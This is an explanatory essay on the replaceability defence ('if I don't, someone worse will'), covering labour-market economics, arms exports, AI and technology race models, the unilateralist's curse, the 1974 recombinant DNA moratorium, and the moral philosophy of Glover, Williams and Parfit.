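A person who says "better me than someone worse" claims that the result would be worse without them, because whoever took their place would be less careful. This is a bolder claim than "it makes no difference", which only means that the result would be the same. If the bolder claim is true, taking part did some good, so they can justify it without step 5, the principle that an act that makes no difference is permissible. "Moral responsibility for harm that would have happened anyway" returns to the philosopher Bernard Williams's famous example of George, a chemist whose replacement at a weapons factory would work with more zeal than he would.

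Testing the claim requires knowing how much of the work others would take over and how much worse they would do it. People who defend themselves this way usually talk about how much worse the others would be and assume that those others would take over all of the work.

### Partial replacement

Suppose that one of many sellers withdraws one unit of a product from the market. The price rises, so other sellers offer more and buyers buy less. Let S be the number of extra units that the other sellers offer for each dollar the price rises, and D the number of units by which buyers cut their purchases. If the price rises by p dollars, the two responses together must account for the missing unit, so Sp + Dp = 1 and p = 1/(S + D). The other sellers therefore replace

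S/(S + D)

of the unit, and total sales fall by the remaining D/(S + D). If sellers and buyers respond equally strongly, others replace half of it and total sales fall by half a unit. "Someone else would have sold it" is then half true. It is completely true only if buyers will take the same quantity at any price.

A seller who is more careful than the others can therefore still make things worse. Suppose the careful seller's unit does 70 per cent as much harm as anyone else's, and others would have replaced half of it if the careful seller had stayed out. Selling the unit adds 0.7 units of harm and prevents 0.5, a net increase of 0.2. Taking part reduces harm only if the careful seller's unit does less than S/(S + D) times as much harm as a rival's, which here is half.

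### Jobs

The same arithmetic applies to jobs, with workers as the sellers and employers as the buyers. Much of the writing on this comes from effective altruism, a movement whose members try to work out how to do the most good. Some of them argued that a person could take a well-paid job in a harmful industry and give much of the salary to charity, since someone else would otherwise do the harm.

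80,000 Hours gives career advice to people who think this way. Its early post *The replaceability effect* supposes, for the sake of argument, that investment banking does harm. If an ethical graduate turned down a banking job, someone else would get it. That person would probably care less about ethics when making decisions, and would give away far less money. The post grants that some harm remains.

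Benjamin Todd, who helped to found 80,000 Hours, had already pointed out in *Which ethical careers make a difference?* (2012) that comparing yourself with your replacement is too simple, because the replacement leaves another job open, which someone else fills, and so on down a chain. To find the effect on a whole field, 80,000 Hours asked in *What does economics tell us about replaceability?* (2014) how many more jobs exist in it, on average, when one more person joins.

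| How the field hires | Extra jobs when one person joins |
|---|---|
| The number of places is fixed, as in British medical schools | about 0 |
| Workers can easily move to other fields, as in banking | less than 0.5 |
| Workers strongly prefer this field, as in charities | perhaps 0.5 to 1 |
| The employer takes everyone who is good enough | about 1 |

These are informed guesses, because economists have measured how workers and employers respond in very few individual fields. According to the 2014 analysis, if a thousand extra workers would change a labour market, one extra worker has a thousandth of that effect on average, even if he or she usually has none.

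Under the rule for sellers, a newcomer who adds 0.3 of a job to the field has to do at least 30 per cent less harm than a typical colleague for joining to do any good. In a field that takes every qualified applicant, the newcomer would have to do almost no harm.

The last row of the table is disputed. In *Replaceability arguments are overblown*, Kuhn gave the example of the trading firm Jane Street, which he said hired every qualified person it could find, so a recruit took nobody's place. A commenter replied that firms set their standards partly by how crowded the whole sector is, so as more people enter, the standards slowly rise and keep others out. Todd, also in the comments, put the usual figure at 0.2 to 0.8 extra jobs, a range too wide to settle many real decisions.

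80,000 Hours' *‘Replaceability’ isn’t as important as you might think (or we’ve suggested)* (2015) apologises for the organisation's early suggestions that a worker's direct effect is typically near zero, which it had sometimes used as a partial defence of potentially harmful jobs. The article stresses that an employer may not find anyone else at the same salary, and that even if a worker's true effect is only half of what it seems, "50% of a lot of harm is still a lot of harm." It also raises the concern that people had been put off useful jobs because they assumed others would do them just as well.

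Another of Todd's points counts against the "better me" argument. Employers usually offer a job to the candidate they expect to do it best, and someone who is better at harmful work does more harm. A careful chemist whose nerve agent stays stable in storage may do more harm than a less skilled one whose agent degrades. For the argument to hold, the researcher's greater scruples must prevent more harm than her greater skill causes.

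The philosopher William MacAskill, another founder of 80,000 Hours, gave the fullest statement of this defence in *Replaceability, Career Choice, and Making a Difference* (2014). He imagines Sophie, who takes a job as an engineer at a petrochemical company to give her salary away. Someone else would have taken the job, and since Sophie cares about climate change, she may emit less carbon dioxide than that person would have. MacAskill concludes that nobody is worse off, and that even the people whom climate change hurts most would ask her to accept. He does not extend the argument to jobs such as hit man or concentration camp guard.

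His conclusion that nobody is worse off requires Sophie to fully replace another engineer. If her arrival instead adds 0.3 of a job to the industry, she has to emit at least 30 per cent less than a typical engineer to avoid raising total emissions, and few engineers have enough freedom in their work to do that. Her donations might still do more good than the extra emissions do harm, but then she would be weighing some people's gains against other people's losses.

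MacAskill's real-life example is Oskar Schindler, who ran munitions factories for the Nazis, deliberately made them less efficient than another manager would have, and used his earnings to save 1,200 Jews. This is a much stronger case than Sophie's. Schindler controlled a whole factory, so he could slow production a great deal, and the lives he saved were a known benefit to weigh against the harm of the munitions.

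### Arms sales

Governments that export weapons use the same defence. People once used it to justify British arms sales to South Africa, and the Trump administration used it in 2019 when American lawmakers voted to suspend arms transfers to Saudi Arabia and the United Arab Emirates. The fear is partly that the replacement seller would be worse, because a buyer that turns to America's adversaries may come under their influence.

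The Stimson Center's *If we don't sell it, someone else will* (2023) disputes that buyers switch so readily, arguing that they weigh many costs before turning to another supplier. Saudi Arabia's army, for example, drives American Abrams tanks, and a different tank would require new spare parts and training. In such cases, S in the formula is small for some years, and suspending sales does reduce what the buyer gets.

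S can grow, however, if a refusal lasts. The United States once denied Australia a technology that protects fighter aircraft electronically. According to *Arms export controls and the proliferation of military technology*, Australia spent many years developing its own substitute, with some success, until the United States granted it access. Australia then dropped the work in 2009. The refusal may therefore have created a rival supplier for a time, although the causes are still debated.

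The claim to be the better seller has less support. *Business as Usual* (World Peace Foundation, 2024) compares the major exporters' arms sales to countries at war in this century. Its researchers found no clear case of a major exporter stopping sales when war broke out, whatever its stated policy. Exporters that stayed out of a war were mostly giving up small, poor customers or governments they already disliked. Russia supplied arms to the most wars, but the World Peace Foundation judged the difference between it and the American and western European suppliers relatively minor. A British or American official who says "better us than the Russians" might still be right about influence or particular weapons, but these findings don't show that stricter written standards lead to much more restraint in wartime.

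Arms exporters behave better when a shared rule binds them. Major exporters seem on the whole to obey arms embargoes, even though they could profit by ignoring them and would face no formal punishment for doing so. Some weapons may still reach embargoed states by another route. In *Arms imports in the wake of embargoes*, Bove and Böhmelt (2021) look for signs of this in the arms imports of neighboring countries, because smugglers often move weapons across those borders. Looser agreements may achieve less. A writer for the World Peace Foundation (*Towards a world with a greatly reduced arms trade?*) thinks that the Arms Trade Treaty has not changed the size or nature of the trade, though he knows of no study that has evaluated it.

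### What the defence needs

The arms exporters' record suggests that the argument holds only if the careful party's standards survive competition. A company that sells only to responsible customers, or tests its products for longer, loses sales and time. If it gives up those standards to keep its place, it becomes just one more competitor.

A second danger is that a careful newcomer speeds everyone up. The rate model can show how this compares with the benefit of the newcomer's care, again with invented numbers. Suppose that four careless groups are racing to build a technology, each with a success rate of 0.25 a year, and that whichever finishes first runs a 10 per cent risk of catastrophe. A careful fifth group would run a risk of only 5 per cent. If it joins, it has a one in five chance of finishing first, so the average risk falls from 10 to 9 per cent. But the average time until someone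 succeeds also falls, from 12 months to 9.6. If each year of preparation lowers the risk by one percentage point, losing 2.4 months adds back 0.2 points, so joining still reduces the risk by 0.8 points overall.

Suppose that competition erodes the careful group's standards until its risk is 9 per cent. Joining then lowers the average risk by 0.2 points, and the lost time cancels this out. If the four rivals also respond by working faster, at 0.3 a year each, joining makes catastrophe more likely. The example also favours the careful group by assuming that the danger ends once anyone finishes. If the careless groups finish a few months later and run the same risks, coming first achieves little unless the winner can stop the others or protect against them.

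Careful companies may also influence rivals for the better. 80,000 Hours' *Should you work at a frontier AI company?* (2023) gives the example of Anthropic, an AI company whose founders said they wanted to make AI safer. In 2023 Anthropic published a policy on what safeguards it would need as its models became more capable. This seems to have influenced OpenAI and Google DeepMind, which wrote similar policies within a year or so. That is evidence that a careful entrant can change what its competitors do, though a written policy matters only if it changes later decisions. The "AI developers" section discusses the companies' own case for entering the race.

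The careful party must also be able to leave when the standards fail. The same 80,000 Hours guide warns that pay at AI companies often rewards people for staying, and that some stay longer than they think they should. Until a public outcry in May 2024, OpenAI used financial incentives to get departing employees to sign agreements that barred them from criticising the company or mentioning the agreements. Rotblat also had to keep his reasons secret when he left Los Alamos. Leaving may be harder for a company than for an employee, because a company has investors to repay and staff to pay.

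The hardest condition to check is that the judgement "I am the better one" is not self-serving. If each of five groups believes it is the most careful, at least four are wrong. If scrupulous people turn such jobs down, that is a reason to doubt the scruples of anyone who accepts, including the person who argues that a replacement would be worse. Someone who makes this argument sincerely can say beforehand what they would do differently from a typical colleague and what would make them resign, and let an outsider hold them to it.

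For employees, the kind of job may matter more than the person's character. The 80,000 Hours guide recommends some roles that aim directly at reducing risk, such as security or safety research, and generally advises against work whose main effect is to speed up AI. It treats replaceability as a weak argument, partly because high salaries and fast hiring suggest that AI companies are short of talent, which puts them near the bottom row of the table. A safety researcher there can argue that her work is useful without claiming that somebody worse would have taken the job. But *Several promising software engineers have asked me*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, doubts that one extra researcher would improve the odds much, even one who resists the incentives.

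### Working slowly on purpose

Some people go further and take a harmful job in order to do it badly. Glover (2003), in *Nie ma znaczenia, czy postąpię tak czy inaczej*, the Polish translation of a 1975 essay, considers a scientist who joins a chemical weapons project he thinks should not exist. He needs the money more than the other candidates do, and he plans to work as slowly as he can without being sacked, so that the project makes less progress.

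Whether the plan works depends on how the laboratory hires. If it has one post to fill and the slow worker does 60 per cent of what a keen one would, he reduces that post's output by 40 per cent. If it hires everyone who is good enough, he displaces nobody, and his 60 per cent adds to what the others produce.

Glover worried mainly about what the plan would do to the scientist. He thought that consequences can justify particular lies, but that a policy of lying every day is much harder to defend, because people cannot easily keep one part of their mind separate from the rest. Deceit at work may spread into the rest of the scientist's life. Even if it doesn't, he may feel disgusted with himself, and going over his reasons again may not help, just as an atheist brought up to attend church may still feel guilty about staying in bed on a Sunday. Glover took this disgust seriously because he thought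 people generally need some self-respect to act morally at all.

The scientist's colleagues see only that he took the job. His acceptance makes the research look a little more respectable to those who value his opinion, and if he campaigns against chemical weapons in his spare time, he looks like a hypocrite. If he had refused on principle, he could have campaigned freely and perhaps found more useful research to do.

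An insider may also come to believe in the work. In *Henry West's Commentary on "What Job You Can Accept"*, West discusses Gerald, who is offered a job with a pesticide maker. One friend suggests that he could slow the work down, and another that he could steer the firm towards less harmful products. West does not find the first idea completely absurd, since subversion sometimes hurts an enemy more than open attack. But Gerald might stay for years among people who believe in what they are doing, and begin to convince himself that it has to be done. MacAskill saw the same danger for Sophie, who might start keeping her salary, and suggested that she announce her intentions publicly so that backing out would embarrass her. Someone secretly working slowly can't do that, and his employer, his friends and eventually he himself may find it hard to tell his sabotage from an ordinary lack of effort.

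Glover accepted that, despite these effects, taking the job might have better consequences if the scientist has little influence on anyone, a large family to support and almost no chance of other work.

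## When every group uses the same argument

Glover's scientist assumes that if he turns the job down, another candidate will accept it. The other candidate may be assuming the same about him. Suppose that only two laboratories could make a certain pathogen, and that each would prefer that nobody made it. Each goes ahead because it expects the other to. Each can then say truthfully that someone else would have done it, but this is true only because both believed it. If neither had expected the other to start, neither would have started.

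### Two games

Game theory, the mathematics of choices whose results depend on what others choose, helps show when this happens. Suppose each of two laboratories must either restrain itself or proceed, without knowing what the other will do. The table gives one laboratory's payoffs in two games, the prisoner's dilemma and the assurance game. Higher numbers mean outcomes it prefers, counting everything it cares about.

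| This laboratory's choice | The other restrains itself | The other proceeds |
|---|---|---|
| Restrain (both games) | 3 | 0 |
| Proceed (prisoner's dilemma) | 4 | 1 |
| Proceed (assurance game) | 2 | 1 |

In the prisoner's dilemma, each laboratory does one point better by proceeding, whatever the other does. Both therefore proceed and get 1 point each, although each would have got 3 if both had held back. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) describes a race between AI companies in similar terms, in which every company spends less on safety than it would like and none gains on the others. A promise to hold back doesn't help, because a laboratory that was sure its rival would hold back would do best to break its own promise.

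The assurance game differs only in that proceeding alone is worth 2. Let q be the chance that the other laboratory restrains itself. Restraint is worth 3q on average, and proceeding is worth 2q + (1 − q), or 1 + q. Restraint is at least as good whenever q is 50 per cent or more. Both laboratories hold back if they trust each other that much, and both proceed if neither does.

In the prisoner's dilemma, a laboratory does better by proceeding whether or not anyone else would do the work, so it doesn't need to claim that someone else would. In the assurance game, proceeding is the better choice only if that claim is more likely true than not. People who use the replaceability argument treat the assurance game as if it were the prisoner's dilemma. They assume the rival's decision is fixed, when the rival may be trying to guess theirs.

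It can be hard to tell which game people are in. Joliot told Szilard in 1939 that he favoured a pact if every relevant laboratory joined, which fits the assurance game. But his colleagues later recalled wanting credit and money, which sounds more like the prisoner's dilemma.

The risk of an accident can turn one game into the other. If a laboratory that proceeds alone has an even chance of an accident that wipes out its gains, its expected payoff falls from 4 to 2 (assuming the other payoffs already allow for accidents). *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (2026) summarises a related result by Fudenberg and Koh, who modelled two firms that choose how fast to advance and would both suffer in any disaster. Only a low risk keeps them racing for ever, but holding back together is harder if they can hide their progress. A company that offers to pause if its rivals do, as some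 AI companies have, therefore needs some way to check whether they have paused ("AI developers" covers these offers).

### A race in which teams choose how careful to be

Groups that proceed also decide how many precautions to take. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models n teams racing to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a random capability between 0 and μ and chooses a safety level s between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). A team's score is its capability minus its safety level, and the team with the highest score wins. The winner's AI works with probability s and otherwise causes a disaster. Every team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0 and a rival's success at 1 − e, where e, the "enmity", measures how much it minds losing.

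Suppose first that no team knows any team's capability, including its own. All teams choose the same safety level s, and each has a 1/n chance of winning. A team that lowers its safety by a small amount ε raises its chance of winning by ε/μ. Winning instead of a rival is worth s × e, so the expected gain is εse/μ. But there is a 1/n chance that the team would have won anyway, in which case it has only added ε to the chance of disaster, so the expected loss is ε/n. Teams stop lowering their safety when the gain equals the loss, at s = μ/(en). The chance of disaster is then 1 − μ/(en), or zero if μ is at least en.

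The next table applies the formulas of Armstrong and colleagues with e = 1 and μ = 4, which means a team can gain up to four times as much from capability as from dropping every precaution.

| What the teams know | Risk of disaster with two teams | Risk of disaster with five teams |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing, not even their own capability | 0% | 20% |
| Only their own capability | 8% | 33% |
| Everyone's capability | 23% | 45% |

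With more teams, each has a smaller chance of winning and so less to lose by being reckless. In the top row, four teams would all choose complete safety, and the risk rises from zero to 20 per cent when a fifth joins. The fifth team could correctly say that somebody would have built the AI without it, but it would be overlooking its effect on how the other four behave.

Knowing rivals' capability is dangerous because teams can then see when the race is close. If everyone's capability is public, the leader's safety level settles at its lead over the second team divided by e, so a narrow lead means few precautions. If teams know only their own capability, the weak ones take more risks. But when capability matters much more than precautions, adding such teams can lower the overall risk instead of raising it. At μ = 10, for example, the risk is 0.5 per cent with five teams and 1.3 per cent with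 two, because a weak team is less likely to win against four others than against one.

The risk falls in every case when teams mind less about losing. With five teams and μ = 4, halving the enmity lowers the three risks to 0, 4 and 27 per cent. Armstrong and colleagues suggest that teams could reduce enmity by building trust, sharing discoveries or merging.

The earlier result that public knowledge makes a race more dangerous depends partly on the assumption that the best score always wins. Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023), in *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races*, added luck to a race between two states. A state that learns its rival's capability may find that they are close and cut corners, or that they are far apart and compete less. They found that public knowledge is more dangerous than private knowledge only when a small lead nearly decides the race.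 In other races, a laboratory that reveals its progress may lead its rivals to take fewer risks.

Teams cannot stay out in either model. *Safety Not Guaranteed* describes a different model in which states choose whether to use a risky technology, and a laggard that is only moderately hostile to the leader holds back unless it catches up. People who are behind seem less willing to hold back. In the simplified AI race of *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026), participants who were behind chose unsafe development more often. They also based their choices on what their opponent had just done, which is some evidence that people's restraint depends on what others do, though participants in an experiment don't face a real disaster.

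### The unilateralist's curse

Groups can get a bad result even without competing. *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity* (Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg, 2016) considers groups that care only about the common good and judge a project independently. If any one of them can launch it, the most optimistic group decides. Suppose the project is harmful and each of N groups has a chance p of mistakenly thinking it good. The chance that at least one proceeds is 1 − (1 − p)^N. If p is 10 per cent, that chance is 41 per cent with five groups and 88 per cent with twenty.

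These numbers can also be used to test the replacement claim. For any one of the five groups, the chance that at least one of the other four would proceed is 34 per cent. A group that went ahead and said someone else would have done so anyway would be wrong about two times in three, and when it was right, the other group would also have been making a mistake by going ahead.

Bostrom and colleagues give the example of Thomas Austin, a landowner who imported a dozen or two rabbits to Australia in 1859, expecting them to do little harm. Rabbits later destroyed large areas of farmland. Many people could have introduced them earlier, yet Australia had virtually no wild rabbits before Austin did so.

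If all five groups obeyed a majority vote, the chance of a mistake would fall from 41 per cent to about 1 per cent. Groups that can't communicate can still each consider what it would imply if no other group favoured the project. In one version of the model with four groups, each should proceed only if it estimates that the project's net benefit is at least as large as the typical error in such estimates.

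One objection is that mavericks have often been right, and Bostrom and colleagues concede that history doesn't clearly favour conformity. Daniel Ellsberg leaked the Pentagon Papers, which revealed how badly the Vietnam War was going, although most colleagues with access presumably thought he shouldn't. *The Unilateralist's "Curse" Is Mostly Good*, a forum post, emphasises this concession. Successful mavericks may be more memorable than harmful ones, however. Even if the objection is sound, it doesn't support the replaceability argument. The case for Ellsberg is that the leak was good, whether or not another official would have leaked the papers.

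### "What if everyone did that?"

Many people would ask the scientist who takes a job in chemical weapons, "What if everyone did that?" Glover discusses a reply by the philosopher David Lyons, who argued that this question, properly asked, always has the same answer as "What if I do that?", because the description of the act has to include everything that affects its results. The question then becomes what would happen if every qualified biologist who was offered such a job accepted it when someone equally able would otherwise take it. Nothing would change, because each would fill a place that another would have filled.

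Two other philosophers, Gertrude Ezorsky and J. H. Sobel, proposed limits on how much the description of an act may include about other people's behaviour. Sobel showed that the test then gives distinct answers in cases like the prisoner's dilemma. If a laboratory has to leave out the fact that its rival is proceeding, asking what would happen if everyone proceeded counts against proceeding. Glover objected that ignoring what others will do can be disastrous. A state in a nuclear standoff might apply the test, conclude that it should disarm, and be destroyed because it was the only one that did. He thought following the test in such a case was noble but was no longer a way of judging acts by their consequences, and he set the test aside.

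In his 1980 book *Utilitarianism and Co-operation*, the American philosopher and lawyer Donald Regan imagined two people who can each push a button. The result is worth 10 if both push, 6 if neither does, and 0 if only one does. If neither pushes, each can truthfully say that pushing alone would have made things worse, yet together they have missed the result worth 10.

Under Regan's cooperative utilitarianism, each person should find out who else is willing to cooperate, then do their part in the best joint plan, given how the non-cooperators will behave. This avoids the disarmament problem, because a hostile state counts as unwilling and the others plan around it. In the nerve-agent case, if every chemist who could do the job is willing to cooperate, they should all refuse, and none can cite the others as an excuse. If one is determined to take the job, the replacement claim is true because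 of him, and the rest should look for the best plan given his choice, such as working on an antidote. The theory is hard to apply when people can't find out who is willing.

### The recombinant DNA moratorium

In both games, each laboratory prefers joint restraint to a race. So if a group says it is proceeding only because others would, it has given a reason to support a rule that binds them all. Fermi and Rabi proposed such a rule for the hydrogen bomb. Biologists adopted one in 1974 for recombinant DNA research, which joins genetic material from different organisms.

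One laboratory had already tried holding back alone. In 1971 Janet Mertz, a graduate student of the biochemist Paul Berg at Stanford, planned to put genes from a monkey tumour virus into *E. coli*, a bacterium that lives in the human gut. Berg suspended the work after another scientist warned him that it might spread a cancer gene. According to *Asilomar, Gene Cloning’s Origins, and Its Commercial Fate* (Yi, 2025), Mertz found an easy way to join the DNA in June 1972 but destroyed the molecules without putting them into bacteria. By March 1973 Stanley Cohen, who worked down the hallway, and Herbert Boyer in San Francisco had put joined DNA into bacteria, using bacterial genes. By October Berg's own student John Morrow had cloned frog genes with them, without telling Berg.

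Within nine months, others took the step that Mertz had declined to take, and Berg's laboratory lost priority. But they used genes that looked much less dangerous than the tumour virus, so the replaceability argument failed at step 3, the premise that the replacement's version would have been no better.

Cohen and Boyer's result alarmed other biologists, and the US National Academy of Sciences asked Berg to form a committee. The committee's letter, which Cohen and Boyer also signed, appeared in *Science* and *Nature* in July 1974. It asked scientists throughout the world to put off experiments that might give bacteria new toxins or antibiotic resistance, and experiments that joined animal virus genes to DNA that could multiply in bacteria. An international meeting would then decide what to do. *Asilomar Across the Atlantic* (Cassata and de Chadarevian, 2025) reports that Berg's colleagues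 had presented the letter's contents at meetings in Belgium and New York State weeks earlier, and that the Belgian audience generally agreed.

Almost any well-equipped laboratory could have ignored the letter, because it had no legal force and the method was easy. The Swiss-based biologist Charles Weissmann recalled that one colleague suspected the Americans of setting up a "closed shop", in which they would keep exploring their early results while everyone else stopped. A pact can preserve a leader's advantage, so those behind have more reason to distrust it. *The IAEA Solution* describes a model in which a leader can sometimes sustain such a pact by sharing other discoveries with a laggard that gives up one technology. Berg offered scientists from other countries a share in writing the rules. He put the Cambridge biologist Sydney Brenner on the organising committee, and European governments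 paid towards their scientists' travel. Almost a third of the participants came from outside the United States.

The moratorium held until the meeting, at the Asilomar conference centre in California in February 1975. It probably held because it lasted only seven months, covered only two kinds of experiment and was expected to end, and because the people best placed to break it had signed it. Researchers also had less to gain from breaking it than they would have had a few years later, although Stanford applied for a patent on Cohen and Boyer's methods in November 1974, during the moratorium. Influenza researchers later paused their own work in a similar way (covered in "Bird flu and horsepox research").

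At Asilomar the scientists replaced most of the ban with safety precautions matched to the risk of each experiment, and the US National Institutes of Health (NIH) turned these into guidelines in 1976. The guidelines did not bind privately funded work. By then laboratories were racing to make human insulin in bacteria, which made their situation more like a prisoner's dilemma. In early 1977 a researcher in San Francisco cloned rat insulin genes using a carrier that the NIH had not yet certified, and his colleagues kept working with the clones after discovering the breach. An observer in Boyer's laboratory wrote that among the young scientists "it seemed almost chic not to know the NIH rules." Boyer's company, Genentech, avoided the rules legally by building its insulin gene from chemicals. This method was also safer because it could not carry over unknown animal or virus genes.

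The rules were looser by the end of 1978, partly because the danger looked smaller. Stich (1978), in *The Recombinant DNA Debate*, pointed out that an epidemic could happen only if someone made a dangerous microbe and it escaped, survived outside and outcompeted natural ones. Experiments could estimate the chances of escape and survival, which set an upper limit on the risk of an epidemic. By 1977 biologists largely agreed that the weakened laboratory strain of *E. coli* was safe. In January 1978 virologists at a meeting concluded that cloning a virus's genes was no more dangerous than handling the virus.

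Competition also mattered. In 1976, before the European Molecular Biology Organization (EMBO) had begun its own safety experiments, it told the NIH that tightening the draft guidelines would be unwarranted. In December 1977 its executive secretary, John Tooze, told an NIH hearing that European laboratories were already doing studies that the American rules still blocked. A year later the NIH relaxed its rules and suggested that the burden of proof should fall on anyone who wanted special precautions. The results of EMBO's main safety experiment were not reported until 1980. They showed that none of the recombinant molecules tested was as infectious as the natural virus's DNA. Cassata and de Chadarevian found that EMBO's committee then pressed European countries to match the American relaxation, because stricter rules would leave their biologists "at a disadvantage".

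## Moral responsibility for harm that would have happened anyway

Suppose the nerve-agent chemist has confirmed that her replacement is ready, quick and just as skilled, and that her refusal would change nothing else. Whether she may take the job then depends on step 5, the principle that an act is permissible if it makes no difference. Jonathan Glover tested that principle in 1975 with the example of a scientist who goes to work on chemical and biological weapons. The scientist admits that it would be better if his country did no such research, but he says, correctly, that someone else will do it if he doesn't.

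Glover noticed that this defence would also cover a hired killer, a torturer or a guard at a gas chamber, since someone else would always take the job. Few people would accept it from any of them, yet he thought it very hard to refute, especially for consequentialists, who judge acts only by their results.

### Small differences and no difference

Glover thought the claim "my part is too small to matter" much weaker than "my part makes no difference at all". He imagines 100 armed bandits who each steal one villager's lunch, a plate of 100 beans. A week later they feel guilty, so each takes one bean from each of the 100 plates instead. No villager can notice the loss of one bean, so each bandit tells himself that he has harmed nobody, but the villagers go just as hungry. Glover concludes that when harm is a matter of degree, each act counts for its share of the total, which he calls the principle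 of divisibility. Together the bandits took 10,000 beans, so each is responsible for 100, or one lunch.

This answers a scientist who says his paper was only one of two hundred that made a weapon possible, but it doesn't answer the chemist, who does the whole job herself, because the weapon will exist whether or not she does it. Glover compares such cases to voting. If a candidate wins by a thousand votes, one more supporter's vote contributes nothing to the victory, so that supporter has no share in it.

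He also rejects the reply that it is unfair to leave the effort to others. When eight people turn up to push a car that needs only six, anyone who stands aside makes the others push harder, but staying home on election day doesn't make voting harder for anyone else. Class notes in Pomona College's *Making No Difference* (2019) object that unfairness may be bad even when it burdens nobody. If so, fairness gives scientists some reason to hold back when others are already doing so. A laboratory that broke the recombinant DNA moratorium would have taken advantage of the others' restraint, even if its result would have come out within the year anyway.

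### Side effects and spirals

Glover's main reply is that refusing usually changes something, contrary to step 4. He points to its effects on colleagues and on the scientist's own character, and to the other work the scientist could do. A scientist who worries about chemical weapons will probably look for something useful to do instead, while the other applicants probably don't choose their jobs for their social value. Suppose the scientist's next-best job would do 10 units of good and the other applicant's would do 3. If the scientist takes the weapons job, the world loses 7 units of good, even though the same weapon gets made either way.

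Glover thinks people often underrate a kind of side effect he calls a spiral, in which the number of people who do something affects how many do it next. When people sell a currency, others lose confidence in it and sell too. Similarly, each respected chemist who joins a weapons laboratory may make it slightly easier to recruit the next one. Glover concedes that nobody can say where a spiral begins or how fast it will go, and that one vote more or less for a party with over eight million votes will hardly influence anyone's next vote. But he replies that a tiny share of a very large effect may still be worth counting.

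Side effects don't always favour refusing, and Glover would rather accept that it is permissible for some scientists to take the job than adopt absolute prohibitions. A list of prohibitions covering every act that people defend this way would be enormous, and he sees no principle for deciding what belongs on it.

Although he did more than any other philosopher to defend step 5, he worried about what would happen if many people reasoned like this, since most are inclined to favour themselves. He thought the step could be true and still do harm if people believed it, and concluded that those who accept the argument should sometimes not say so in print. The Victorian utilitarian Henry Sidgwick had expressed a similar thought.

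### George the chemist

The best-known case comes from Williams (1973), in *Utilitarianism For and Against*. George, who has just finished a doctorate in chemistry, is in poor health and can't find work. His wife's job supports the family, which is hard on their small children. An older chemist offers to get him a job at a laboratory researching chemical and biological warfare. George says he opposes such research. The older man replies that if George refuses, the laboratory will continue and the job will go to a man with no such scruples, who would probably pursue the research with greater zeal. George's wife sees nothing particularly wrong with the work.

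George has an even stronger justification than the nerve-agent chemist, because the research would probably go faster if he refused. A utilitarian, who wants the greatest total well-being, would say George should obviously accept the job, but Williams thinks that answer is wrong.

He begins with what he calls negative responsibility. If only outcomes matter, people are just as responsible for what they fail to prevent as for what they do, so George would be responsible for his rival's zealous work. Williams objects that this ignores the rival's own plans. George's refusal gives the rival an opportunity but doesn't make him take it. In a second case, Jim, a botanist travelling in South America, comes upon soldiers about to shoot twenty Indians. The captain offers to free the others if Jim kills one himself. Williams writes that if Jim refused and the captain said "you leave me with no alternative",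 the captain would be lying. One could say the same of a laboratory director who claims that a rival left him no choice.

Williams's central argument concerns integrity, in the sense of being whole. People build their lives around commitments, and one of George's may be opposition to these weapons. A utilitarian has to treat that commitment as one source of satisfaction among many, and drop it whenever other people's plans mean that doing so would produce more satisfaction overall. Williams thinks it absurd to ask this of George or anyone else, because it would alienate him from the convictions his actions come from.

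Williams's point does not rest on George feeling guilty. He argues that if taking the job is right by utilitarian standards, guilt about it is a mistake, and a consistent utilitarian should give it little or no weight. He also doubts that George's example would influence anyone, because George isn't in the public eye and other people's motives are probably fixed already. He thinks philosophers accept claims about such side effects on thin evidence because the claims lead to the respectable conclusion. Two years later, Glover relied on both kinds of effect, but only in some cases.

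Williams thinks that "someone else would do it" can sometimes count. He supposes that utilitarians are probably right about Jim, who can save nineteen lives by killing a man who would die anyway. He leaves open why Jim's case differs from George's. One possible reason is that the people Jim can save are standing in front of him, while George would only slow down research that may one day kill somebody.

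### "Not through me"

Glover calls this kind of refusal the Solzhenitsyn principle. In his Nobel lecture, the Russian novelist Alexander Solzhenitsyn said that an ordinary brave person can refuse to take part in a lie. The lie may even rule the world, he said, but "not through me". Glover's first objection is that the refuser avoids guilt while other people usually suffer the consequences. He also points out that moral feelings can be wrong. Someone revolted by animal experiments may consider their medical benefits and decide that the first reaction was excessive, without losing any integrity. The principle also depends on the disputed doctrine that doing harm is worse than knowingly letting it happen.

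Glover borrows a story from Dostoevsky about a wicked old woman in a lake of fire. An angel tries to pull her out with an onion, because she once gave one to a beggar. When other sinners grab hold of her, she kicks them away, saying that it is her onion, and the onion breaks. Glover thinks the story would apply to Jim if he refused to shoot on the ground that he had read Bernard Williams and had to keep his integrity, whatever happened to the nineteen. If Jim said only that he couldn't bring himself to shoot, Glover would see a fine quality that influenced him too strongly. In Glover's view, one can admire a person whose refusal was wrong, just as one can excuse a person whose act was wrong.

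Williams replied in a later essay, *Utilitarianism and Moral Self-Indulgence*. He argued that the charge is fair against someone motivated by concern for his own purity, but that a person of integrity is usually not thinking about his integrity, and that George, for example, would be thinking about the weapons.

Even if this reply succeeds, Williams's argument from integrity gives George a reason to refuse only because he hates these weapons. It gives his zealous rival no reason to refuse. A physicist who finds the problem technically sweet also gives up no commitment by working on it. The argument is therefore a much stronger defense of people who want to refuse than a case against people who accept.

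### Two killers

In *Reasons and Persons*, the philosopher Derek Parfit (1984) questions Glover's assumption that an act can be wrong because of its effects only if that act by itself makes things worse. He imagines that X and Y shoot a man at the same moment and that either bullet alone would have killed him. Although the man dies, neither X nor Y alone makes him worse off, because the other's bullet would have killed him anyway. This is overdetermination, in which two or more causes are present and each is enough to produce the harm.

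In Parfit's second case, X tricks the man into drinking a poison that will kill him painfully within minutes. Before it takes effect, Y kills him painlessly. This is pre-emption, in which one cause produces a harm that another would otherwise have produced. Again, neither X's act nor Y's leaves the man worse off than he would have been without it.

Parfit thinks it absurd to conclude that neither did wrong. He argues that an act that harms nobody by itself can be wrong because it belongs to a set of acts that together harm someone. Here, the man would have lived if both X and Y had acted differently. Parfit counts only the smallest group of which this is true, which excludes people who merely happened to be involved. In a third case, Y kills the poisoned man painlessly because that is the only way to save somebody else. Y would not have killed him if there had been no poison, so only X has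 harmed him. Y resembles someone who joins a bad project only to limit the damage.

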